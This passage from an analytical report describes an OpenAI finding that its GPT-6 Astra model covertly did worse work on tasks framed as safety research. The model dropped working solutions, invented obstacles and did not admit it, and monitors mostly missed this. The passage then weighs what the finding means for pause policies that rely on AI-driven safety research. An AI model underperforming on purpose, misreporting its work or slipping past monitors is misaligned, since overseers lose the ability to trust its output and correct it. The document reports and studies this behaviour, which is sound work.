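OpenAI also found, on 4 November 2026, that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it, for example by dropping solutions that worked or inventing obstacles. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described matched coding tasks as safety research, compared with 16% when OpenAI described them as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

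This is not evidence that the model was trying to prevent a ban. Its worse performance went together with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI could not identify the exact cause. A direct test would compare what a model does when told that a ban is coming with what it does when told that one is not. OpenAI instead compared how the model performed under two descriptions of the same kind of work.

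The finding does matter for how much a pause would achieve. Plan A and the AI Futures Project's quotas both rely on AI systems to do much of the safety research. If all safety research were affected as much as those coding tasks were, it would proceed at about 63% of its normal speed. In Gan's scenario, that is too slow for the one policy known to keep both promises. The coding tasks may be unrepresentative, but developers would need to check whether they are before relying on a year of such research to make the next model safe.
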